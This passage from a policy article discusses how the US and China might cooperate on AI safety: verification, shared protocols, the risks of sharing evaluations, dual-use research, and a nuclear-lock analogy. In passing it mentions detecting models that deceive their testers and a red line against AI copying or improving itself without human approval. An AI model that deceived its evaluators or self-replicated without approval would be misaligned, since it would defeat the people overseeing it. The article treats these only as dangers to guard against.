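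Separation would remove this easy check. American companies already block many Chinese users from their closed models, and China's draft export controls could restrict access to China's best models. The two governments would then have to trust each other's test reports or appoint evaluators from a third country whom both would let in. Rules about models that companies use only internally would be even harder to check, since outsiders might not know the models exist.

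### Safety work that rivals can share

The November dialogue was supposed to cover how to test AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is a sensible subject for cooperation, but not the safest one. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined the risks of joint research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Such research could advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

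Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work:

- Verification, such as ways of confirming how much computing power a training run used. They considered this a promising area, since each country benefits if the other can prove that it is keeping an agreement.
- Protocols, such as common procedures for managing risks or reporting incidents. These also looked suitable, because a procedure can be useful without saying anything about how a model works.
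- Evaluations of what models can do. Sharing these is riskier, because a realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and the results may show a rival where a model is strong or weak.
- Shared infrastructure, such as computers on which both countries' researchers run experiments. This can expose confidential work and give each side a way into the other's systems.

The risk of cooperating on tests depends on how much detail the two countries share. Officials could agree on how many times to try each task, how to report failures and what counts as helping someone build a weapon, without exchanging the tasks. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could then test their own countries' models separately and compare conclusions. If they exchanged the questions about laboratory work that identify a model capable of helping with a bioweapon, they would also give each other some of the information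 needed to make one.

Some research that sounds purely protective also helps armed forces. Teaching a vision system to recognise a pedestrian in fog makes cars safer, but the same work could help a missile recognise a tank under camouflage. Methods that make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably would be just as useful in a military planning system. Carnegie's test of how much safety a technique adds for each gain in capability is useful for judging such research, though people will often disagree about the numbers.

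Nuclear weapons offer a comparison. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile, and knowing the general idea didn't help Moscow build missiles. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that sharing became harder as the locks became more complex, because useful help then required close contact between weapons engineers. In the 1990s Washington declined to share the technology with China.

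Much AI safety research can still be shared by publishing it. For example, a laboratory can publish a way of detecting when a model is deceiving its testers, and a rival can try it without either visiting the other. Scientists from the two countries have also kept meeting outside government. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers agreed on red lines, including that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval. Such meetings can't bind developers, but they give officials a list of dangers that experts in both countries already recognise.
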